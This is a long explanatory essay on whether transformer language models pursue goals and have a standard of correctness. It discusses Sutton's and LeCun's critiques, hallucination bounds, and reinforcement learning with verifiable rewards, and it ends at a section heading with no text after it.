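# Can transformer language models reason toward goals and tell right answers from wrong ones?

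## What the question asks, and how a transformer produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes the start of a text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A program picks one piece, appends it and runs the network again. Almost every such model in wide use is based on the transformer, a design that a team mostly at Google published in 2017. In a transformer, each position in the text draws information from other positions through an operation called attention.

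Critics have long argued that a language model only continues text, and so has no goal and no standard by which an answer could be wrong. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, holds this view. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, argues that a model's small errors compound as the text grows. Defenders point to the tasks the models complete. The two sides often mean different things by "the model", which can be a network design, the result of a training run, or a product with a calculator and a web browser attached, and a claim that is true of one may be false of another.

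### One sum, token by token

When a transformer is given the text "17 + 26 =", a program first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the network handles. Tokens may be words, parts of words or single characters. If every digit and sign is its own token, this text has six. The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

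Each layer does two things. Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at every position the layer computes a query, a key and a value, and it compares the query at position t with the keys at all positions up to t. The comparison gives weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

oₜ = Σ aₜᵢ vᵢ (over all i ≤ t), where aₜᵢ is proportional to exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d)

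and d is the length of the query vector. Several such operations, or heads, run side by side in one layer. At the equals sign one head might put most of its weight on the 7 and the 6, another on the 1 and the 2. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately, and could turn "7 and 6" into "ends in 3, carry 1". That division of labour is invented for the illustration, but Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, found a similar one when they took apart a small transformer that multiplies four-digit numbers. Heads in its first layer each attended to a pair of digits and stored information about their product at that position, and heads in the second layer fetched the stored products as they were needed.

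After the last layer, the vector at the final position yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. One such run through the fixed stack is a forward pass. With made-up numbers, two passes might give:

| Next token | After "17 + 26 =" | After "17 + 26 = 4" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| anything else | 0.05 | 0.05 |

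The model generates the tens digit first, although that digit depends on a carry from the units, which haven't been written yet. The 0.12 probability on "3" corresponds to the answer 33, which a person would get by forgetting the carry. If the program picks "4", it appends that token, and a second pass gives "3" the highest probability. Generating one token at a time, each based on all those before it, is called autoregressive generation. The probability of the whole answer is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. If the program randomly draws the wrong "3" first, the procedure doesn't delete it, and the next pass starts from "17 + 26 = 3".

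### What training adds to the bare predictor

The network gets its weights from next-token prediction. For each position in the training text the loss is

L = −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token that actually comes next. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, over and over, to lower the average. If a page continues the sum with "43", the tens digit costs −ln 0.80, about 0.22. If the page holds a pupil's mistake and continues with "33", the same prediction costs −ln 0.12, about 2.12, and the update pushes the probability of "3" up. Arithmetic appears nowhere in the formula. The answer 43 does well because most people who write out this sum write 43.

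Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, based a philosophical argument on this fact. He argued that when we prompt a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was", we are asking which words are likely to follow in the public corpus of English, and that the model handles "Twinkle twinkle" in the same way, although completing it involves no fact about the world. He concluded that the model itself "has no notion of truth or falsehood, properly speaking". He limited this claim to the bare network. He thought it at least made sense to ascribe beliefs to a whole system built around one, although the simple chatbots of the day did not qualify.

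Developers now rarely stop at the bare predictor. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems and an automatic check scores each attempt. Suppose it answers the sum eight times, with five 43s and three 33s. The check gives 1 to each 43 and 0 to each 33, for an average of 0.625. A common kind of update then raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers in proportion to 1 − 0.625, and lowers it for the wrong ones in proportion to 0.625. The training signal now comes from the check instead of from how often people write 33, but the network and its forward pass work as before. For Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, this stage used 51 million sandboxes, or small isolated virtual machines, according to codepointer in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Shanahan thought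 that his point still held after fine-tuning on human feedback. A reward computed from the answer itself is a harder case for him because it supplies the external criterion he found missing, though only during training and outside the network.

A chain of thought is text that the model writes between the question and the final answer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one forward pass can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. Writing "7 + 6 = 13, carry 1" puts the carry into the context, where later passes can attend to it. Bai and colleagues give the example of 12 × 34, where the chain records the partial products 48 and 360, then their sum, 408. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain before answering. The chain can determine the answer before the model starts to write it.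 Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that once their model had finished its chain, the probability of the move it then output went to 1, so that probability was a poor guide to the model's uncertainty.

Test-time search uses extra computation when the model is run to generate, compare and revise several candidate answers. With a 0.72 chance of success per attempt, five independent attempts at the sum include the correct answer, 43, at least once about 99.8 percent of the time. This helps little unless the system can pick out the correct answer. A majority vote works when the correct answer is also the most common one. Harder problems need a verifier, which is anything that judges a candidate answer, such as a proof checker, a plan validator or another model.

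### What would count as reasoning toward a goal

Goal-directed reasoning means choosing steps because they lead to a specified outcome, and changing them when they no longer do. The second requirement is harder to meet. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that psychologists distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit on this basis, because a habit is relatively insensitive to the value of its outcome. Neither definition requires the system to want anything.

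Arghal and colleagues ran a test of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model moved through a small grid maze toward a goal square. It fetched the key in every run when a locked door blocked the way, and in 17 percent of runs when the researchers removed the door but left the key. So the model mostly fetched the key when doing so was useful, though some of its behaviour looked like habit. Three quarters of the moves that strayed from a shortest path went toward the useless key. In a maze with two equally short routes, one of which had the key on it, the model picked up the key 67 percent of the time.

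Failure at a task is weak evidence that a goal is missing, since the system may simply lack the skill. Everitt and colleagues try to subtract skill out with the ratio

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

in which R is the model's average score, R₀ the score of random moves, and R* the score it would reach if it made full use of abilities measured separately on subtasks. A clumsy model can still score 1. In one task the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from noisy measurements of the blocks. Many models measured too few times, although they estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole job. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. The eight models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies, so the scores say little about the systems of late 2026. The ratio remains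 useful as a way of asking the question.

### Where a standard of correctness might sit

A "notion of correctness" may be part of the training objective. The right answer is then the next token in the training text, if the model is trained on next-token loss, or any answer the check accepts, if it is trained on a verifiable reward. The phrase may also mean a signal inside the network, a pattern of activations that differs between right and wrong answers. Researchers look for such patterns with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations. Or it may mean behaviour, such as rejecting 33, trying again, or declining to answer.

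A network might carry a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones without that signal affecting what it writes. A model might also write "let me check that" without having such a signal, because such phrases are common in its training text. Shanahan argues that because the bare model only predicts words, its mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of what it predicts.

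A toy experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) suggests that this step needs more support. Andreas generated 10,000 short encyclopedia articles by three types of author. The first type believed one set of propositions, the second believed another, and the third believed both sets, including the contradictions. He then trained a small network on the text without author labels. A probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the author type with 98 percent accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, 89 percent of what it generated fitted that type. The network had developed a signal for author type that steered its output, although the loss included no term for authorship.

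The network was an LSTM, an older recurrent design, and its world was artificial. More importantly, it tracked who was writing rather than whose answers were right. A predictor that detects signs of a careless pupil should give 33 a higher probability. Text prediction can therefore produce internal signals that nobody explicitly trained for, but we have to test case by case whether one of them tracks correctness.

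### Where a limit might lie

Failures need to be sorted in the same way. If the limit is in the architecture, no setting of the weights would do the job. If it is in the training objective, suitable weights exist, but gradient descent on that loss with the available data does not reach them. If it is in the surrounding system, the network lacks a tool, memory or verifier it needs. The effects of architecture and objective can be distinguished in practice. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) recounts an analysis of transformers with different objectives. In those that predict the next token, information about earlier text fades through the layers, while those that fill in masked words first lose information about the token at each position and later rebuild it.

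Multiplication shows how easily one claim passes for another. Commentators often cite it as something transformers cannot do, and Bai and colleagues chose it for that reason. Number the digits of the factors a and b from the right, starting at 0. Digit k of the product is then

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10, where sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k

and rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column before. The middle digits draw on the most pairs. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 80,800 examples with four-digit factors.

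| Training | Layers | Products entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 2 | under 1% |
| Question and answer only | 12 | under 1% |
| Worked steps, gradually removed | 2 | 100% |
| Question and answer, plus a loss on the running sum | 2 | 99% |

The lower rows show that two layers are enough to multiply four-digit numbers once the weights are right. The top two rows alone would suggest that the architecture cannot multiply and that making it bigger does not help. With ordinary training, the network learned the outer digits but never learned the four digits c₃ to c₆. It got about 81 percent of individual digits right but almost no complete answers.

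The next-token loss alone is not enough to explain the failure, which arose when the loss was combined with data that hid the intermediate steps. The network in the third row also trained on next-token prediction throughout, but its training text spelled out the steps at first, then dropped eight tokens of them at each stage until only the question and answer remained.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the long-range dependency comes from writing numbers in a line rather than from multiplication itself. When the digit products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, multiplication needs only local steps, which a model with 321 parameters can carry out. Writing numbers in a line may well explain why the task is hard to learn, but it is not an absolute barrier at this length, since the successful networks of Bai and colleagues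 also took their digits in a line.

The software around a model can also affect its answers. Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models that multiply correctly may be using a tool. If so, their success is evidence about the product, and it remains open whether the network can do the arithmetic itself. The surrounding software can also cause failures. On its launch page for K3, Kimi (2026) warns that output may become "highly unstable" if this software fails to pass the model's earlier thinking back to it. To a user, the model would seem to have lost track of its reasoning, even though the software was at fault.

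### What "transformer" covers in 2026

People arguing about "the transformer" usually assume it has full attention in every layer. That design needs a lot of compute and memory on long texts, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length and the model must store a key and a value for every earlier token. Linear attention avoids this by compressing the earlier text into a fixed-size state, which in K3 is one 128 × 128 matrix per head. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* that the model can then no longer retrieve individual past tokens directly. Hybrid models therefore keep full attention in some layers and use less demanding mechanisms in the rest. Qwen3.5 4B has three linear layers for each full one, and Granite-4.0-H 1B has nine, according to *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026).

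Hybrids have spread quickly. Among documented releases from 14 major model families, Tan and colleagues count none in 2022–23, 9 of 25 in 2024–25, and 17 of 27 in 2026 up to late September. Their category includes models that only alternate between attention over the whole text and attention over a nearby window, so the counts overstate the move away from attention. All eleven high-performing open-weight models in their comparison keep some way of retrieving individual tokens. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka reports in *Attention Mechanism Distribution* that xLSTM 7B is the only one of the 101 entries in his gallery of designs without self-attention. The makers of the strongest closed models publish much less about their designs.

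K3 is a fair example of current transformer design. It has 93 layers, of which 69 use linear attention and 24 attend over the full text. In K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in November 2026, those 24 layers each select up to 2,048 earlier positions per query. Raschka observes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that most of the new parts in K3 are more efficient versions of old ones. *Shifting Mechanisms* likewise describes the long-context gains that motivate hybrids as mainly computational.

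The change in layers has a limited effect on the dispute over goals and correctness. A hybrid like K3 still turns a context into probabilities for the next token, is first trained to predict the next token, and writes its answer one token at a time, so objections to any of these apply to it in full. But a mathematical proof about what attention can compute, if it assumes full attention in every layer, does not automatically apply to a network in which three out of four layers work from a compressed summary of the text.

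## Sutton's argument that a text predictor has no goal and no right answer

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more of it. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) observes that AI methods built on computation have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human knowledge. Developers often cite it as a reason to make language models bigger, but Sutton expects language models to be overtaken too, because they depend on text that people wrote. He explained why in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

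### The premises

The argument came out piecemeal in conversation. In order, it runs:

1. An action is right or wrong only relative to a goal. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward.
2. A substantive goal concerns the world outside the system.
3. Predicting the next token does not change that world. "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them."
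4. So next-token prediction is not a substantive goal.
5. A language model has no other goal.
6. So there is no right thing for it to say.

Sutton didn't state the fifth premise separately, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. He takes the first premise from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.

The third premise is true of pretraining, because the text already exists and the probability that the network assigns to "43" can't change it. Once the model is in use, though, each token it produces joins the context and may reach a reader or a computer's command line. Sutton himself relied on this when Patel suggested that next-token prediction is literally a prediction about what comes next. He answered that the next token is what the model should say, which makes it an action and not a forecast of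 how the world will respond. It is fair to call the model's output a prediction during pretraining and an action during use. Premise 3 shows that pretraining never rewarded the model for the consequences of its words, but not that a finished model's words can't serve a goal.

Sutton also claimed that a model with fixed weights cannot learn from surprise. If a user sends a reply that the model would have given a low probability, nothing in the network changes. This claim is independent of the argument about goals, because a chess program can pursue checkmate with fixed weights, and a weather model could update itself every hour without having a goal.

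### Patel's replies and the exception for mathematics

Patel first answered that next-token prediction is itself the goal. When Sutton replied that this is not a goal at all, Patel granted that it wasn't a goal about the external world, but cited language models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He said such a model seems to have the goal of getting mathematics problems right, and asked why developers couldn't extend this to other domains.

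In his reply, Sutton gave up premise 5 for mathematics. He said that systems there can have the goal of finding a proof, and that "they are in some way given that goal". He considered mathematics a special case because it resembles standard planning. A system can compute the consequences of a mathematical step from known rules, whereas in the empirical world it has to learn what its actions lead to.

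That difference is real, but it concerns knowledge of consequences, not whether there is a goal. Developers can reward a robot for opening a door just as they reward a model for finding a proof. The robot may need a lot of practice to learn how the door behaves. After the concession, Sutton's case depends on how much of the world a language model can learn about, which experiments can test.

The two also disagreed about what imitation is good for. Patel proposed that pretraining on human text gives a model a "prior", a reasonable starting point from which it gets some answers right, so that later training has successes to reward. Sutton rejected this because prior knowledge must be an early guess at some truth, and he thought the language-model framework doesn't define that truth. Later in the interview, he said more mildly that nothing in principle prevents people from starting with human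 knowledge and then adding methods that scale, but that in practice this has always turned out badly because researchers get locked into the first approach. This is a prediction based on the field's history, and a model that started from text and then learned well from reward would be evidence against it.

Patel also appealed to human learning, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody could reason out from scratch how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed with Henrich's account but said that such copying is a small addition to trial and error, which people share with other animals. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Much of the disagreement arises because Sutton has infants and squirrels in mind while Patel is thinking of mathematicians and engineers.

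Patel's example of surprise was a model that writes out one approach to a problem, notices that it is wrong and starts again. Sutton repeated that models "will not be surprised by what happens next" and will make no changes because of it. This is correct about a model's weights but too strong about its behaviour. If a model runs a program and the program returns an error, later forward passes attend to the error message, and the model can write something different because of it. Goal-directed reasoning requires a system to change its steps when they stop leading to the outcome, and changes within the context can meet that requirement. These changes last only as long as the context does, unless the surrounding software saves them.

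### Learning that never stops

By 2026 Sutton had narrowed his criticism to pure generative AI. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a talk in which he described discovery as three steps: produce variations, evaluate them and keep what works. He said pure generative AI lacks the evaluation step, so a good new idea "flickers into existence" and is lost. But he also listed systems that he considered "capable of true creativity and true discovery", including AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code is a language model with tools around it. Its code either passes tests or fails them, which Sutton accepts as evaluation. On this account, the surrounding system can supply the standard of correctness that the language model lacks.

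Sutton still objected that the models' weights are fixed. He and his former student Khurram Javed repeated the objection in August 2026 in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital. Asked whether assistants that remember their users are learning from experience, Sutton replied, "Their weights never change." Javed explained that a model has already learned how to respond to different states, and that new context changes its state without adding to what it has learned. He had no objection to any amount of pretraining or post-training. His only disagreement, he said, was that "We don't let them learn after that." Sutton called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, and estimated that language makes up 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence.

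Sutton and Javed want agents to keep learning endlessly because of what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. Everything an agent knows is therefore a rough approximation, which it must keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. For this reason, Sutton regards synthetic data, or training examples generated by a program, as a mistake. Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Someone would already have to understand bat-like flight to write a useful simulator for it. Sequoia Capital's interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation and done well. Javed answered that their engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it, and he wants the agent to do that work itself.

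The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. When a network updates all its weights on a single new example, it tends to damage what it learned before. Sutton called this "totally curable" and described two remedies:

- Each weight gets its own step size, which the system also learns. Most weights then barely move when a new example arrives, and the change falls where it is needed.
- The network keeps growing new units with random weights, and ordinary training tests whether they are useful. An algorithm called continual backprop, which Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature*, does this. Standard training uses random weights only at the start, and that variety eventually runs out.

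Javed thought these methods could work for large language models if developers used them to train a new model from the beginning. So he attributes the limit to the training procedure, not to the transformer. He also described Cursor, a company that makes programming software, as a partial exception to the rule about fixed weights, because it updates its autocomplete model from its users' behaviour. Cursor pools data from many people into one large batch, which reduces forgetting, but no single user can teach the model something private.

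In July 2026 Sutton left Keen, John Carmack's AI company, to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). His new company, Oak Lab, which he founded with Javed, hopes to run a trillion parameters on that much power. Javed conceded that this is impossible today, since holding that many numbers in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton expects efficiency to double every 18 months, or improve about 100-fold in ten years, so the plan requires a system that could run on 2,000 watts now. The design, called OaK for "options and knowledge", is meant to let an agent set itself subproblems and build increasingly abstract skills by solving them. Sutton told a conference in Shanghai that nobody can build it yet, and that artificial general intelligence might take 5, 10 or even 20 years (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*).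 His alternative is therefore still a research programme, with no results yet to compare with those of language models. He is right, however, that most deployed models stop learning on release.

### What a model learns from text without errors

Premise 6 can be tested more exactly by considering a model trained on text that contains no falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that such a model would, in general, still produce some. Their proof ties the rate at which a model generates errors to the rate at which it misjudges whether a statement is an error.

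They start with a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts V and errors E. The training distribution p gives no probability to errors. The model assigns its own probability p̂(x) to each text x, and err is the total probability it gives to E. Now turn the model into a judge. Half of the test items come from p and half are errors picked uniformly at random, and the judge accepts x as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Write err_iiv for the share of items it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then for any model,

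err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

where δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)| and A is the set of texts that the judge accepts.

The proof starts from the fact that twice err_iiv equals the probability under p of the texts that the judge rejects, plus the fraction of all errors that it accepts. The model gives every accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so that fraction is at most the chance that the model generates an accepted error. The probability of the rejected texts under p is at most δ more than the chance that the model generates one. Some rejected texts are errors and the rest are valid texts, each with a probability of at most 1/|E| in the model, so the valid ones add up to at most |V|/|E|. Adding these bounds shows that twice err_iiv is at most the model's error rate plus |V|/|E| plus δ.

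For example, suppose p always gives a certain person's true birthday, but the model's training sample happened not to include it. There is one valid date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information about the date spreads its probability evenly, at 1/365 each. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the true one, and err_iiv is one half. A is empty, so δ is zero. The bound gives err ≥ 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 percent, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7 percent.

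A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors if that answer counts as valid. But it puts all its probability where p puts none, so δ is 1 and the bound no longer implies any errors. Next-token training discourages this behavior. If a model gives too much or too little total probability to the texts in A, rescaling that probability lowers the loss, so training that reaches a minimum should leave δ small. Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. For example, a system that combined a calculator with a small database and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

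The bound assumes error-free training data and a clean split between valid and invalid texts. It is informative only when errors far outnumber valid answers and δ is small. It doesn't assume a transformer, or even a model that generates one token at a time, so it doesn't support the idea that the transformer architecture causes the errors.

Kalai and colleagues derive a more practical version for arbitrary facts, which have no pattern to learn. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The figure is approximate because of a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The correction is nearly 12 percentage points for a million examples and about 1.5 for a hundred million.

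Part of this analysis supports Sutton. Pretraining does not reward truth as such, and a model that honestly abstains has a higher loss than one that guesses in proportion to the odds. But premise 6 needs weakening. The same analysis treats every text predictor as a classifier of validity, which can be accurate wherever valid text follows a pattern. Base models seldom misspell words, and models rarely get a country's capital wrong because each capital appears many times in the data, even though nobody gave them the goal of being right about capitals. However, the researchers drew the line between V and E themselves, and a model whose probabilities follow that line does not necessarily use it as a standard.

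After pretraining, a model's behavior depends on how people grade its answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything, got more than three quarters wrong and still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state the penalty for a mistake. If a wrong answer loses three points, answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. When the scoring rule was included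 in the questions, GPT-5-mini scored higher than o4-mini.

### Putting a right answer into training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check scores each answer, supplies what Sutton said was missing, at least during training. There is now a right thing to say in the sense of premise 1, because only some answers earn reward. Premise 3 no longer applies, because the model's output determines the feedback it receives.

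Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each attempt with the average of its group, as in the example of 17 + 26, and then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose that a model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. The advantage of attempt i is

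Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

which comes to (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 for each correct attempt and (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one. These advantages are the weights in the update, and the eight add up to zero. Every token in an attempt gets the same weight, so a blunder in a solution that ends correctly gains probability along with the rest.

The choice of reward matters, as it does in a benchmark. If the check scores "I don't know" as 0, that answer gets the same −0.58 as a confident mistake, and the model learns to guess.

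The model learns nothing from a problem when all eight attempts fail, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, this happens to 92 percent of groups. A goal of this kind can guide a model only if the model already reaches it sometimes.

### When a reward for the answer produces the steps

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues turned this into a theorem in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026). Their task uses two chains of numbered points, such as 3→8→1→6 and 5→2→7→4. The model sees the links in an arbitrary order, followed by a starting point, say 8, and has to name the end of the chain containing it, 6. It may write other points first, and it stops when it writes the end of either chain. The reward is 1 if that last token is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of which points came before it.

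A transformer of fixed depth cannot always answer in a single step, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, but it can succeed by writing one point after another. The reward alone doesn't favour the direct route, 1 and then 6, because a long route that goes back and forth but stays on the right chain also earns full reward.

The theorem shows that training still finds it if enough of the examples are easy. Let c be the share of training problems that start within a fixed small distance of the end, and n the length of the chains. After training time of order n²/(cε²), the model takes the correct next step with probability at least 1 − ε from any starting point, including those that never occurred in training. If every training problem instead starts far from the end, at a distance proportional to n, the model's behaviour stays within ε of its initial behaviour until training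 time is exponential in n.

An untrained model sometimes jumps to an unrelated point, and after a jump it is equally likely to finish on either chain. When the model starts far from the goal, nearly every attempt includes a jump, so the average reward stays close to one half and a small improvement in the model's steps hardly changes it. When the model starts next to the goal, a slightly stronger tendency to step forward raises the reward immediately. That tendency then carries over to longer problems because the step is the same everywhere.

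The proof covers a very simple network with one layer of linear attention, in which training adjusts only the attention weights. It assumes exact gradients, and its positive half requires the training problems to be easy or hard, with none in between. Ran-Milo and colleagues dropped several of these assumptions in experiments and saw the same pattern. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, to solve systems of equations, with a reward based on the final answer and its format. They tested it on problems of complexity 15, where complexity measures how much reasoning a problem requires.

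| Training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| Complexity 15 only | 52.9% |
| Complexity 1 to 15, mixed | 96.2% |
| Complexity 1 to 10, mixed | 91.6% |

The model in the last row never trained on problems as hard as those in the test, yet it did far better than the model that trained only on problems that hard. On a version of the task where the equations form a single chain, the researchers had a language model classify 100 correct solutions. It classified 98 of them as tracing the chain back from the question and then computing forward, a procedure the reward did not specify.

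The theorem assumes that the untrained model favours a forward step over a backward one, if only slightly, and the reward then amplifies that preference. Patel gave pretraining a similar role in the quarrel over imitation. Sutton objected that there can be no prior knowledge before there is a definition of what is right, but in this case the useful bias came before the definition of a right answer.

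### New abilities or more frequent ones

Researchers dispute whether such training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more frequent. The dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), in which Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. The trained models scored higher than the base models at small k but lower at large k. The base models could also already produce the reasoning in the trained models' solutions, and the researchers concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, could go beyond those limits.

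A hypothetical example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose training makes a base model more reliable but less varied, raising its success rate on problem A from 30 to 90 percent and lowering its rate on problem B from 2 percent to 0. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 16 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

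Pass@k can overstate a model's ability when the answer is easy to guess. The chain task has only two possible answers, so a model that moves at random is right half the time and reaches a pass@10 of 99.9 percent. By this measure, it can already do the task before training. But if it steps forward with probability one half, it follows a 20-step chain without a mistake only about once in a million attempts. After successful training, it does so almost every time. Whether training has added a new ability depends on how many attempts are allowed and whether a right answer reached through wrong steps counts. Yue and colleagues' argument is stronger for tasks where lucky guesses are unlikely, such as writing programs that must pass many tests.

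*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems, can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. The chain theorem makes this plausible because it shows how success on easy problems can supply a signal that hard problems alone do not. Neither view threatens Sutton's first premise, because making right answers more frequent already requires something that defines them as right. The dispute matters more for his hope of discovery through experience. If Yue and colleagues are correct, a model that learns from reward in this way will mostly get better at finding answers it could already reach after pretraining.

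## LeCun's compounding-error argument and the path-star graph

A model that nearly always picks a good next token can still fail at a long task, because every token is another chance to go wrong. Yann LeCun has made this central to his case against language models. In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) showed a slide with a tree of all possible token sequences and a tree of "correct" answers within it. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the text out of the correct tree. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

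P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 1%, the probability that the answer is still correct is 37 percent at 100 tokens and 0.004 percent at 1,000. A better model only delays the decline. Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the probability halves about every 0.69/e tokens, which is 69 tokens at e = 1% and about 690 at 0.1%. LeCun concluded on his slide that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The redesign he has in mind would plan with a learned model of the world.

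### What the formula assumes

Miranda accepts the algebra but questions the three assumptions behind it: that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from an error. LeCun has acknowledged the independence assumption. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, he called it a strong one in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. A slide LeCun (2025) showed at New York University also adds the words "assuming independence of errors".

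The error rate is probably not constant. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite measurements in which only 5 to 10 percent of tokens depend on long-range context, while the rest become more predictable as the text grows. If 5 percent of the tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carry a 1 percent risk of error and the others carry none, the answer is right with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. If every token carried that risk, the probability would be 0.004 percent. The probability still falls exponentially with length, but at one-twentieth the rate. The decline is no longer exponential if the risky tokens become rarer as the text gets longer. Arbuzov and colleagues think they often do, and that the probability of success need not fall with length at all where a task has a fixed number of them.

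The assumption that errors are independent matters less than LeCun's caveat suggests. The chance that a text has no errors is the product, over all tokens, of the chance that each token is correct given that all earlier ones are. What the model does after a mistake doesn't affect this product. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) write the formula this way in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, with e as the error rate when all earlier tokens are correct.

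The evidence favours LeCun on whether one error makes others more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes. Keeping only the most recent turns in context let the models carry on for longer, but this works only if the task doesn't need the older turns. Prompting the models to check themselves did not fully remove the effect. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) had already found that errors in generated text accumulate faster than they would at a constant error rate per token.

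The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a defender of LeCun's argument, who gives the example of a model playing chess that writes that a queen is gone when it is still on the board. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so the model has seen few examples of how to continue after one, and it goes on as if the statement were true. Researchers who train systems to imitate experts know this problem well, because a learner that only watches an expert never sees how to recover from situations the expert avoids.

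The remaining assumption is that errors are unrecoverable. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) restates it, saying that an early error "cannot be rolled back by the model itself". The wrong token does stay in the context, but a later token can correct it. A commenter on the forum post objected that a model writing out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one, so the probability of error can go down as well as up. LeCun's defender granted this for factual errors, but replied that a long enough text still takes the model far from its training data.

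### Adding a chance of recovery

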